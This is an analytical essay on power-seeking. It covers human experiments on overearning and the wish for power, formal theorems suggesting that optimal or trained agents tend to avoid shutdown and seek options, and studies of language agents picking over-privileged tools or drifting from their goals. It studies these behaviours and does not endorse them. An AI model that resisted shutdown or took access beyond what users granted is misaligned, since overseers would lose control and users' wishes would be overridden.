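People sometimes pursue a resource even when it has hardly any breadth. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee, Yu and colleagues, 2003) examines what it calls a medium, a token such as points or money that has no value in itself but can be traded for something people want. AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes the paper's best-known experiment, in which students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task and vanilla.

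A second group faced the same choice, except that the tasks earned points to exchange for ice cream. The six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task earned 100. Vanilla required 50 to 99 points, and pistachio required 100. In this group, more than half of the students chose the longer task and took pistachio, although the points had no other use.

The students can't have wanted the extra 40 points for flexibility, since those points added only a flavor that most people in the first group had passed over. Hsee and colleagues suggest that a medium creates an illusion of advantage, because 100 points looks better than 60. A medium can also hide diminishing returns, since every extra hour of work may earn the same number of points even though the things those points buy matter less and less. Or the students may have read the points as prices and concluded that pistachio was the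 better product. The paper's three other studies found similar effects, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the ice-cream experiment.

*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) reports on people who earned more than they could consume. In one experiment, participants listened to pleasant piano music for five minutes and could press a key to interrupt it with an unpleasant noise. Some of them earned a chocolate for every 20 noises. They could eat their chocolates only in the next five minutes and knew in advance that they couldn't take any away. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), they earned 10.7 chocolates on average, which took about 214 noises, and ate 4.3, which would have taken about 86.

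Some of the surplus could still be insurance, since people may not know how hungry they will be. A second experiment makes this less plausible. Participants earned jokes instead of chocolates, and all the jokes appeared on a screen within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many saw each one disappear too quickly to enjoy it. The best number of jokes was about 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but those who first thought about how many they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier afterward.

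*Overearning* calls this behavior mindless accumulation, in which people go on earning until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. In a blog post on the paper, Bownds (2013) also quotes the finding that denying people their excess earnings disrupted the habit and made them happier. If participants had valued the surplus for itself, briefly thinking about the right number should not have removed nearly all of it. Boredom may have contributed too, since they had little else to do for five minutes. Hsee is cautious about extending the results to life outside the laboratory, where people have sensible reasons to save.

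*When enough is not enough* provides some independent support. In a laboratory study with 153 participants and real rewards, greedier people overearned more. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that they did so because they cared more about pursuing wealth, not because they minded the work less. This is closer to valuing money for itself than to mindlessness, so people can overearn either because they want more or because they haven't thought about when to stop.

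### Power as influence and power as autonomy

Psychologists who study the desire for power usually mean something narrower than the ability to reach many different outcomes. They distinguish influence over other people from autonomy, which is freedom from their influence. Autonomy is closer to having many options. Influence can also add to a person's options, but some people may want it just because they enjoy being in charge.

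In 2016, researchers reported nine studies from Europe, the United States and India that compared two motives for wanting power: autonomy and influence. The more people experienced power as autonomy, the more they wanted it, but experiencing it as influence did not predict their desire for it. Gaining autonomy also reduced their desire for power, but gaining influence did not. This suggests a natural stopping point, since people who want power in order to be left alone have less reason to seek it once others leave them alone.

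*Power and Choice* proposes that power and choice can replace each other because both give people a sense of personal control. If so, people who lack one should want more of the other. They needn't overestimate what choosing achieves to want it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that choosing rarely makes people feel more likely to get a better outcome unless it really does improve their chances, although they had expected to confirm that it gives people an illusion of control.

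People who seek influence to gain autonomy may be disappointed. In *Does influence beget autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers combined data from almost 800 people and found that those with a lot of influence did not have correspondingly high autonomy. Managers, for example, may direct many people and still have little control over their own day.

The evidence on replication is mixed and indirect. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated a 2009 experiment on how having influence and autonomy affects people, with 295 participants instead of 113. It partly reproduced the effects on stereotyping but not the effects on the tendency to take action. Neither result bears directly on why people want power. The 2016 studies are numerous and varied, but they came from one team, and no independent replication of their main result appears to exist.

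*The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) offers contrary evidence. Each participant and a passive partner started with $12.30, and the participant could spend up to $2 on the power to change the partner's earnings. Spending more allowed a larger change. Autonomy played no part, because the participants' own earnings depended only on how much they spent, and the partner could do nothing to them.

Suppose each dollar a participant spends lets them raise their partner's earnings by up to $3. A participant who wants to give the partner an extra $1.50 needs to spend only 50 cents. If they spend a whole dollar, half of the power they buy goes unused. Gidseg's participants often bought more power than they used. They chose the partner's earnings almost immediately afterward and learned nothing new in between, so they can't have bought the extra options in case they changed their minds.

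In another version, participants could change only the partner's points, which were worth nothing. Many paid as much for control over the points as for control over the money. Telling the partner about the power-holder's position made no difference either, so Gidseg concludes that people like discretion, meaning a larger set of outcomes to choose from for another person. They therefore value breadth for its own sake, although the options concern someone else's outcome.

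Participants differed widely in what they did with power. About 28 percent never lowered the partner's earnings when they bought power, 10 percent never raised them, and 37 percent did each at least once. The remaining 24 percent bought power no more than once. Among those who never raised the partner's earnings, participants who began by playing for money bought much less power when they later played only for points, so they wanted power at least partly to affect someone's income.

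The 2016 studies and Gidseg's experiment are compatible if people seek powerful positions mainly for autonomy and many of them would also pay a little for control over others. The amounts were too small to show what people would sacrifice for such control outside the laboratory. Some participants may also have bought power because the alternative was to do nothing, much as the chocolate earners may have pressed the key out of boredom. Gidseg's design builds on an earlier experiment by Pikulina and Tergiman, which also found that some people pay for power over others for its own sake. Of the two experiments, so far only Gidseg's has found people buying power they did not use.

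## What the theory of power-seeking proves about agents

Some of Gidseg's participants bought power over a partner's earnings and left part of it unused. An agent that cared only about outcomes, and knew exactly which one it wanted, would never do that. The mathematical theory of power-seeking is mostly about such agents. They don't value power for its own sake, and the theorems describe how often the outcome they want happens to be where the most options are.

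### One fork and four outcomes

Theorists usually work with a Markov decision process, a simplified world of states and actions. At each step the agent takes an action, and only that action and the current state affect which state comes next, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The discount rate, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At a rate of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 after two steps. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward on average.

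Suppose an agent has two actions available. One leads to outcome A, where the agent stays for good. The other leads to a hub, where the agent must choose B, C or D and then stay in that outcome for good. The reward from passing through the hub hardly matters to a patient agent, so the hub is the right choice whenever the best of the four outcomes is B, C or D.

If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we can model the four rewards as independent random draws from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the hub is optimal three times in four. But if we know the agent wants A, with a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else, the hub is never optimal. The three-quarters figure reflects our uncertainty about one agent's goal, or the mix of goals in a large population of agents. It doesn't mean any single agent is 75 percent inclined to go to the hub.

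The probability that the hub is optimal also depends on the agent's patience. An agent that cares only about the next step compares A's reward with the hub's own, and each is equally likely to be higher. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability is 0.5 + 0.25 × the discount rate, so it rises to three quarters for a perfectly patient agent.

### Power as average achievable reward

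Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across a range of possible reward functions:

power of a state = (1 – discount rate) / discount rate × average over reward functions of (most reward achievable from the state – reward of the state itself)

The definition subtracts the state's own reward because the agent is already in that state and can't influence that reward. The fraction in front converts a total over time into an amount per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

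With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single draw averages 1/2, the better of two draws averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4. An agent at A can only stay there, so A has a power of 1/2, while the hub has a power of 3/4.

These values depend on which reward functions we average over. If every one of them gives 1 to A and 0 to everything else, A has a power of 1 and the hub has none. Turner and colleagues point out that even a shutdown state has the most power under a distribution that rewards only shutdown. So power in this sense depends on both the position and the range of goals.

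The definition also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Somebody buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning one, but it seems wrong to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a version that counts only what an agent knows how to do. Their example has five final outcomes, two of which an agent would practically never find by trial and error. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random can expect a reward of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three outcomes can expect 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five can expect 5/6.

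### What the symmetry theorems prove

Assuming independent random rewards is convenient but arbitrary, and the theorems hold without it. Suppose a reward function gives 10 to A, 5 to B, 2 to C and 0 to D. These four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 goes to A in six of them and to B, C or D in the other 18, so a patient agent heads for the hub in three quarters of them. The proportion is the same for any four different numbers.

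Turner and colleagues generalized this argument. One part of a world contains a copy of another if, after we relabel some states, the agent can do everything in the larger part that it could do in the smaller one. They proved that when one action leads to a part of the world that contains a copy of what another action leads to, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the action with more options as favor the other. This holds at every discount rate, as long as the agent can't reach either part by another route.

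The copy has to be exact, including its timing. The hub does not meet this condition because B takes one step longer to reach than A. A second theorem covers the hub by considering agents that care only about their long-run average reward, which the delay does not affect. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states, or of cycles they can repeat forever.

This matters for safety because it applies to shutdown, which Turner and colleagues represent as a state that the agent can never leave. If there are several states in which an agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than any particular one of them, including shutdown. The theorem concerns only where an agent stays, so a robot may well pause in the middle of a room, though it will tend not to stay there for good.

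Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and an agent that behaves optimally. They also count every rearrangement of rewards equally. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions, which makes some rearrangements more likely than others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

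Going to a state with more power can also be a detour. In another of their examples, an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3, and the less powerful state is the optimal choice with probability 2/3. Suppose a large station has trains to three towns, and two of those towns also have trains from a small station on the same line. The large station gives access to more places, but most travelers should go straight to the small one. The claim that optimal agents tend to seek power is therefore not true by definition.

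### Agents that are not optimal, and agents that learn

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. The result depends on whether its decision-making is retargetable, which means that rearranging its goals can switch its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many rearrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller. In the hub example n is 3, which again gives three quarters.

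They illustrate this with Pac-Man, who can either run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, an agent that picks the best outcome survives in four of the six possible orders, and so does an agent that picks the worst. A satisficer, which picks at random among all outcomes above a threshold, has a weaker tendency to survive. With a threshold of 3, it always survives in two of the orders and has an even chance of surviving in the other four.

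The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its goals are, because that agent is not retargetable. It also doesn't apply to an agent that lacks the skill to do anything else. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge under any reward function that Turner and Tadepalli consider. Go-Explore, which explores better, can learn to leave if the reward lies elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that retargetability is part of what makes them useful.

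Turner has since used this point against the claim that danger lies in the set of possible plans, regardless of how an AI thinks. The world determines which plans would work and how much success an agent would give up by acting safely, but whether the agent does so depends on how it makes decisions. Suppose a dangerous plan succeeds 90 percent of the time and the best safe plan 70 percent. An agent that maximizes its chance of success picks the dangerous plan, while one that rejects dangerous plans accepts the lower chance. Even if most successful plans are dangerous, we need to know how the agent searches among them. The filter against dangerous plans does have to be reliable when they make up a high share.

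Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the theory to the goals an agent might learn in training. They start from the premise that training usually fits more than one goal. In the game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so its behavior in training served the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's training behavior was optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of them at random.

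They then place the agent in a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. From there, it can't return to any state it visited in training. Its training behavior puts no limits on the rewards of these new states, so we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state, and the resulting goal fits that behavior just as well.

In the model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. At a discount rate of 0.9, staying in one such state forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 times the reward for a single visit. If the agent can reach that state as quickly as it can shut down, shutdown is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times as large. Swapping the two rewards gives the larger one to the state where the agent can stay, so the agent avoids shutdown. With three such states, at least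 three quarters of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, and with 99 the share is at least 99 percent.

This result depends on several assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar don't allow negative rewards, for instance. An agent penalized at every step might prefer shutdown, which would penalize it only once. The most questionable assumption is that training has no effect on the agent's goals in a new situation. If the agent learned in training to stop when people ask, and still does so in new situations, its goals there are not drawn at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, describes the result as analytic rather than experimental, and treats it as an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a loss.

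### Whether counting goals tells us what an agent will do

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds less convergence than Bostrom's thesis suggests. Gallow assigns an agent random desires about how the whole history of the world should go. In a one-off choice, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options. Gallow extends this to sequences of choices by comparing complete plans. At the fork there are four plans: go to A, or go to the hub and then to B, C or D. An agent with random desires is as likely to prefer "A" to "hub, then B" as the reverse.

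That is correct and compatible with the earlier result. Three of the four plans begin with a move to the hub, so the hub is still the best first move three times in four. Gallow accepts that random desires favor choices that allow more choices later. Gallow also finds biases toward keeping one's desires and toward leaving less to chance, but none toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and acquiring resources.

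The bias against chance can work against power-seeking. If an option could lead to many outcomes, its value is an average of the good ones and the bad ones, so it will seldom be the best of several options. A bid for power with unpredictable results is one such option.

The option that leaves an agent more choices can also be the more dangerous one. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires that settles on a plan and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes another part of the case for instrumental convergence, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

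Thorstad objects to using the number of states to predict what agents will do. Suppose A is shutdown, and we replace it with Thorstad's "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states with independent random rewards, there are now 103 final outcomes, and the hub leads to the best one only about 3 percent of the time. Thorstad argues that if most agents really would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by offering it to them, and if agents would instead recognize that its states are all much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to their behavior.

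A defender can reply that only outcomes an agent might plausibly value differently should count. This seems right, and it often preserves the direction of the argument, because only an active agent can bring about results that differ by almost any standard. But the defender must then give up the figure of three quarters, which depends on our choice to count B, C and D as three outcomes rather than one.

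Thorstad also questions why we should be able to learn anything about an agent from the rearrangements of its values. In Thorstad's example, helping an old lady across the street has a value of 1, robbing her –100, blackmailing her –150 and murdering her –500. There are again 24 rearrangements, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. Nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75 percent chance of becoming a criminal, or that adding more crimes to the list would raise that chance. The process that produced Thorstad's values made some rearrangements far more likely than others.

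Training is also such a process, so the dispute depends on how well it works. Thorstad is optimistic. When asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, the older language model GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act. Training can also leave an agent with the wrong goal, as it did in CoinRun, though that system was far simpler. We can't tell from either example how likely a capable agent is to acquire goals that favor seizing power.

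### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney defends a limited version of convergence, describing each position by the lotteries it makes available. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose the first position.

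In practice, most choices rule out some options. Going to the hub lets the agent reach B, C and D but not A. If the agent could also reach A just as easily from the hub, even an agent that wanted only A would have no reason to avoid the hub.

Suppose an agent must choose between two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can cover all such trade-offs and still predict what random agents prefer.

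| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please would choose the power to veto outcomes over the power to promote its favorite, and an agent that is hard to please would choose the reverse. Neither kind of control is simply more power than the other, and we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing what sort of goals it is likely to have.

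The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better than that. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than about agents with many competitors, for whom bids for power are risky and rule out other things they might want.

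### From useful to pursued at any cost

Even near-absolute power is not always worth the risk of trying to get it. Suppose an agent's present prospects are worth 0.6 to it, near-absolute power would be worth 0.9, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0. It should make the attempt if its chance of success is above 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67 percent. If its present prospects were worth 0.88, it would need a chance of nearly 98 percent.

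Thorstad's bank robbery has a different kind of drawback, which is that it would damage other things Thorstad values even if it succeeded. Thorstad describes two ways an agent could give such damage too little weight. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent cares far too little about human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, it does care, but it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success at that goal outweighs the harm. An agent could therefore sincerely care about people and still be dangerous.

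Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take arguments for catastrophic risk seriously, agree that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. They compare such systems to states, which seek power but may care at least a little about people in other countries.

The theorems also don't establish whether one agent's gain in power reduces another's. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just as useful for saving the whales as for harming people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that anyone's suggestion would settle the matter. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense tends to disempower others.

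### Where one agent's several goals come in

All these results are about many possible reward functions, and most of them would be the same if every agent had only one goal. The mathematics can represent several goals within a single agent as weights, constraints or uncertainty.

Omohundro's robot weights its goals, for example 0.6 for chess and 0.4 for checkers. If outcome A is worth 1 for chess and nothing for checkers, while B is worth 0.7 for each, then A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7, so the robot goes to the hub to reach B. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 0.8 and B still scores 0.7, so the robot goes to A. Once the robot combines its goals this way, each outcome has a single score, and the theorems apply as they would to an agent with one goal. Having two goals makes the hub more attractive only if an outcome beyond it serves both well enough.

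The argument for more options is sometimes stronger when an agent has several goals. Turner and Tadepalli consider a version of Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent earns a fixed reward for each type of item it holds at the end. It can finish with a key if it stays in the first room, or with a key and a sword if it explores three more rooms. If the key is worth 2 and the sword 5, staying earns 2 and exploring earns 7. If we swap the values, staying earns 5 and exploring still earns 7. A skilled agent that values both items should therefore leave the room whatever their exact worth, and we don't need to count rearrangements. Exploring always earns more because the agent can have both items, whereas at the hub it can reach only one outcome.

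A constraint differs from a weight because success elsewhere can't make up for breaking it. Suppose the agent must not harm anyone, and reaching C or D would harm someone. The hub then offers only B, and if we know nothing else about the agent's goals, the chance that entering the hub is optimal falls from three quarters to one half. If the agent could enter the hub only by stealing a password, a rule against theft would exclude it. But if A is the harmful outcome and the others are safe, an agent that follows the rule against harm must enter the hub, whatever its other goals. A constraint therefore reduces power-seeking only if it rules out the way of getting power, or rules out more of the outcomes that power offers than of the alternatives.

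Designers could also try to give an agent an aversion to seeking power as such. Tarsney notes that if agents can have this aversion, no kind of power attracts every possible agent. He still expects the overall tendency to seek power to remain, because if we knew nothing about an agent, an aversion to power would be no more likely than an attraction to it. That assumption of ignorance doesn't hold for an agent whose training specifically targeted the aversion.

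The agent may also be uncertain about its own goal, as in Kreps's theory of flexibility. Suppose it will want A with probability 0.4 and each of B, C and D with probability 0.2, and that the outcome it wants is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. If it learns what it wants while still at the hub, the hub is worth 0.6 and A only 0.4. If it learns too late, it has to pick B, C or D blindly, so the hub is worth 0.2 and A is the better choice. The hub's advantage therefore depends on the agent learning what it wants before it has to choose among B, C and D, and an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal doesn't make the hub more valuable to the agent.

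## What carries over from people to artificial agents

The theorems describe agents by their rewards and options, not by how they work inside. Many of today's agents are language agents, which Tarsney describes as large language models embedded in larger systems. A person states an objective in ordinary words, the model makes a plan, and software carries it out and returns the results to the model. Such an agent often has several objectives. A coding agent might need to fix a bug, stay within a spending limit and avoid opening customer files, while its training also gives it a general tendency to respect people's wishes. Fixing the bug is the focal goal, and the other objectives can act as background goals. A goal here is anything that steadily influences the agent's choices, whether or not the agent has feelings.

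A human finding could carry over to an artificial agent because the agent shares whatever causes the effect in people, or because it learned the behavior from human writing without sharing the cause. Imitation is probably less dependable. A model trained on a lot of writing about dieters might choose lunch as a dieter would, yet do nothing similar when it allocates computing power. So besides checking whether agents sometimes act like people, we need to know what causes each effect in people, whether agents have anything similar, and what an agent would do without it.

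### Breadth from plain arithmetic

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each task it completes. It can spend 3 points per task on a special tool that succeeds 90 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 points per task. Or it can spend 5 points once on a general resource, such as an account on a large computing service, that gives it an 80 percent chance of success on every task. Its expected gain over n tasks is then 8n − 5 points.

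| Number of tasks | Special tool | General resource |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 18 | 19 |
| 10 | 60 | 75 |

The general resource has the higher expected value when there are three or more tasks, although it is less reliable on each one. An agent that simply maximizes expected value will therefore favor broadly useful resources more as its number of tasks grows. Observing this behavior gives us no evidence about whether the agent's goals interact as a person's do.

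The sum is also the same whether the three tasks are of one kind or of three different kinds, but the resource is multifinal only when the kinds differ.

Higher stakes favor the special tool instead. If each task is worth 20 points, the special tool yields 15 points per task and the general resource yields 16n – 5 points over n tasks, so the general resource is better only for six or more tasks. At 30 points per task it is never better, because its lower reliability loses as many points as the agent saves on tools. An agent with a very important goal may thus prefer a specialized means for the same reason the commuter took the bus after a warning from the boss.

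### Limited attention and other people's wishes

Background goals narrow people's choice of means because time, effort and attention are scarce. An agent's operator, by contrast, can run many copies at once, so work on one task need not delay another. But each copy has a limited budget of steps and money, and it reads its instructions, notes and tool results as one long text. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites studies reporting that irrelevant material easily distracts language models, and that longer inputs make them perform worse even when they can retrieve the relevant facts perfectly. A rule at the top of the text could therefore lose influence as the work goes on, even though the agent can still read it. This is the closest counterpart to a person forgetting a goal, though it is an inference that the mechanism is the same.

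If agents are like this, reminding them of people's wishes should narrow the range of means they accept. Suppose the general resource in the example is administrator access that the user would rather not grant, and the agent counts taking it as a harm of 12 points. Before that harm is subtracted, the resource scores 2n – 5 points more than the special tool for n tasks, so the agent will take the access only if it has at least nine tasks. If the agent has come to give the user's wishes less weight and counts the harm as only 4 points, it will take the access with five or more tasks. A reminder that restores the full 12 points would then change its choice whenever it has five to eight tasks. The reminder would not affect an agent that had given the user's wishes their full weight all along.

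The strict version of the multifinality constraints effect is hard to imagine in a useful agent. A coding agent with a background goal of protecting customers' privacy would have to refuse to open a text editor, because opening one does nothing for privacy. The lenient version, which rules out a means only if it harms an active background goal, is more plausible.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They gave agents tasks that any of six tools could complete, three of which carried more authority than necessary. For instance, one tool changed an employee's manager through the normal personnel system, while another wrote directly to the database, bypassing the checks. Labeling each tool with its privilege level reduced premature use of the powerful ones by up to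 19.3 percentage points, but labels in the same format that gave response times did not reduce it.

With most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions.

This is good evidence that a second objective can narrow an agent's choice of means, but not that it does so for the same reason as in people. The agents learned something about the tools from the labels and what to avoid from the instruction. An agent that only weighs advantages and disadvantages should respond to both. But the students in Köpetz's lunch study learned nothing new about food or their afternoons. The corresponding test for agents would repeat a rule they already had.

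### When one goal takes over

If goals compete for control in an agent as they do in people, giving one goal heavy weight should weaken the limits the others impose. But an agent can also break a rule because it has weighed the rule against its task and judged the task more important. The agent in the example takes administrator access at nine tasks even though the user's wishes still count for 12 points. An agent with goal shielding would take it at fewer tasks, because concentrating on the tasks would make those wishes count for less than 12 points.

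An agent that decided its goal outweighed the rule could state the rule and explain why it broke it, whereas an agent that suppressed the rule should be less likely to mention it. This is an inference from reaction times in people, and a model's stated reasoning may not include everything that influenced its choice.

The nearest phenomenon in the AI literature is goal drift, in which an agent departs from its original objective. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as occurring when a temporary subgoal dominates the overall task. A research agent may keep searching a topic after it has found what it needs. In a team of agents, one that checks answers may repeatedly reject correct ones, turning a successful run into a failure. Both behaviors look like commitment to a focal goal and neglect of everything else.

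More detailed evidence suggests that drift often has a different cause. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used a simulated stock market in which an agent could pursue high profits or low emissions, but not both. In one test, the instructions made low emissions an intermediate goal for 32 rounds, after which the agent had to return to profit. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, played those rounds and ten more, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognized that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the environmental stocks that the older model had bought.

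Shielding would make a rival to the current goal hard to think of. These agents could identify the current goal but didn't fully act on it, which looks more like continuing a pattern already in the record. Menon and colleagues say that earlier work also identified pattern-matching as a major source of drift. A person who keeps an old subscription after deciding to save money would be a closer parallel than the hungry dieter.

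In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the models' instructions partway through, from pursuing profit to keeping emissions low. The models almost always pursued one goal completely rather than mixing the two. Goal systems theory predicts something similar when two goals share no means, because people should stop trying to serve both at once. But the instructions gave only one goal at a time, so an obedient agent with no conflict between goals would have behaved the same way.

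### Associations between tools and uses

The proposed cause of dilution is the fan effect in associative memory, and language models show something like it. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) measured how much probability a model assigned to possible answers in a recall task. As in people, the number of associations affected the model's uncertainty, whether the associations came from the prompt or from its training text. The effect broke down when the researchers removed the uncertainty.

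Of the human causes, this one has the most direct evidence in language models. If a model's judgment of a tool depends on how strongly it associates the tool with a task, it should judge a tool with many uses to be less effective for each one, and an agent should therefore undervalue general resources. This prediction assumes that the associations a model recalls affect its judgments of effectiveness, and that those judgments affect its choices. Nobody appears to have tested either assumption in agents.

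Even mild dilution could matter in the cost example. Suppose each additional kind of task makes the general resource look 5 percentage points less likely to succeed. With three kinds of task, its success rate seems to be 70 percent, so the agent values it at 3 × 7 – 5 = 16 points, less than the special tool's 18. With five kinds, the agent values it at 5 × 6 – 5 = 25 points, compared with 30 for the special tool. The agent always values the general resource less than the special tool, although the general resource is better from three tasks on. If all the tasks were of the same kind, there would be no dilution and the agent would choose correctly.

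The result from Roberts and colleagues also suggests that dilution should disappear when an agent already knows how well a tool works, either because it has read "succeeds 80 percent of the time" in the documentation or because it has used the tool a hundred times. Such an agent has little need to judge the tool by association, so dilution should be strongest for unfamiliar tools with vague descriptions. This too is an inference, but it fits the human results for exercise and romantic partners.

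Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* that agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. This doesn't count against dilution, because the agent had only one task and the tools differed in authority rather than in how many of the agent's goals they served, and a tool with sweeping authority can still have only one use. Agents also turned to powerful tools more often after ordinary ones failed, which the cost example can explain without psychology. If a failure lowers the agent's estimate for the special tool from 90 to 50 percent, that tool is worth 5 – 3 = 2 points for a single task, and the general resource is worth 3. In the study's scenarios, however, the failures were temporary, so the agents were wrong to lose so much confidence.

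### Goals that share only some of their means

If Köpetz's curve also applied to artificial agents, an objective such as protecting privacy would most affect their choice of tools when only some of the useful tools also protect privacy.

Part of this follows from a limit on how many actions an agent can take. Suppose six actions serve an agent's first goal, but it can take only four. If three of the six also serve a second goal, it should take those three and one other. If all six serve both goals, the second goal gives it no reason to prefer one over another. So an agent that maximizes expected value would also be more selective when the overlap is partial than when it is complete.

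The two accounts make different predictions when the goals share no means. If the second goal matters about as much as the first, and each further action for the same goal brings less benefit, the agent should divide its four actions between the goals. Under Köpetz's account, it would suppress the second goal and use all four for the first. That would be the most worrying part of the curve for safety, because respect for people's wishes would shape the agent's behavior only as long as some means served both the task and the people.

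The human evidence for this is weak, but testing it in agents avoids one difficulty, because researchers can write a second objective into an agent's instructions instead of relying on a hidden word to activate it. They would still have to check that the agent acts on that objective when nothing competes with it.

### Habits from varied training

Agents can also come to favor broadly useful means through a process that has no counterpart in the experiments on people. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. Suppose that before training, an agent obtains broad access in 20 percent of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 90 percent of the time while the rest succeed 60 percent of the time. If each round of training increases the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success, the share with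 broad access rises to 0.18 / 0.66 = 27 percent after one round, 36 percent after two and 46 percent after three. The agent becomes more likely to acquire access first even though the reward depends only on finishing the task.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a general formula for such changes. For a trait that is visible in the agent's output, it is:

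change in the average level of a trait = covariance between the trait and how much training multiplies each output's probability

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain more probability than outputs without it. In the example, it is 0.07 in the first round, which accounts for the rise from 20 to 27 percent. Biologists know the formula as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population.

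Training can reinforce a trait that accompanies success without causing it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each of which came with another person's suggestion. They rewarded correct answers, whether or not those answers agreed with the suggestion. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

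An agent can come to pursue a useful means instead of the goal it served. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys too. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

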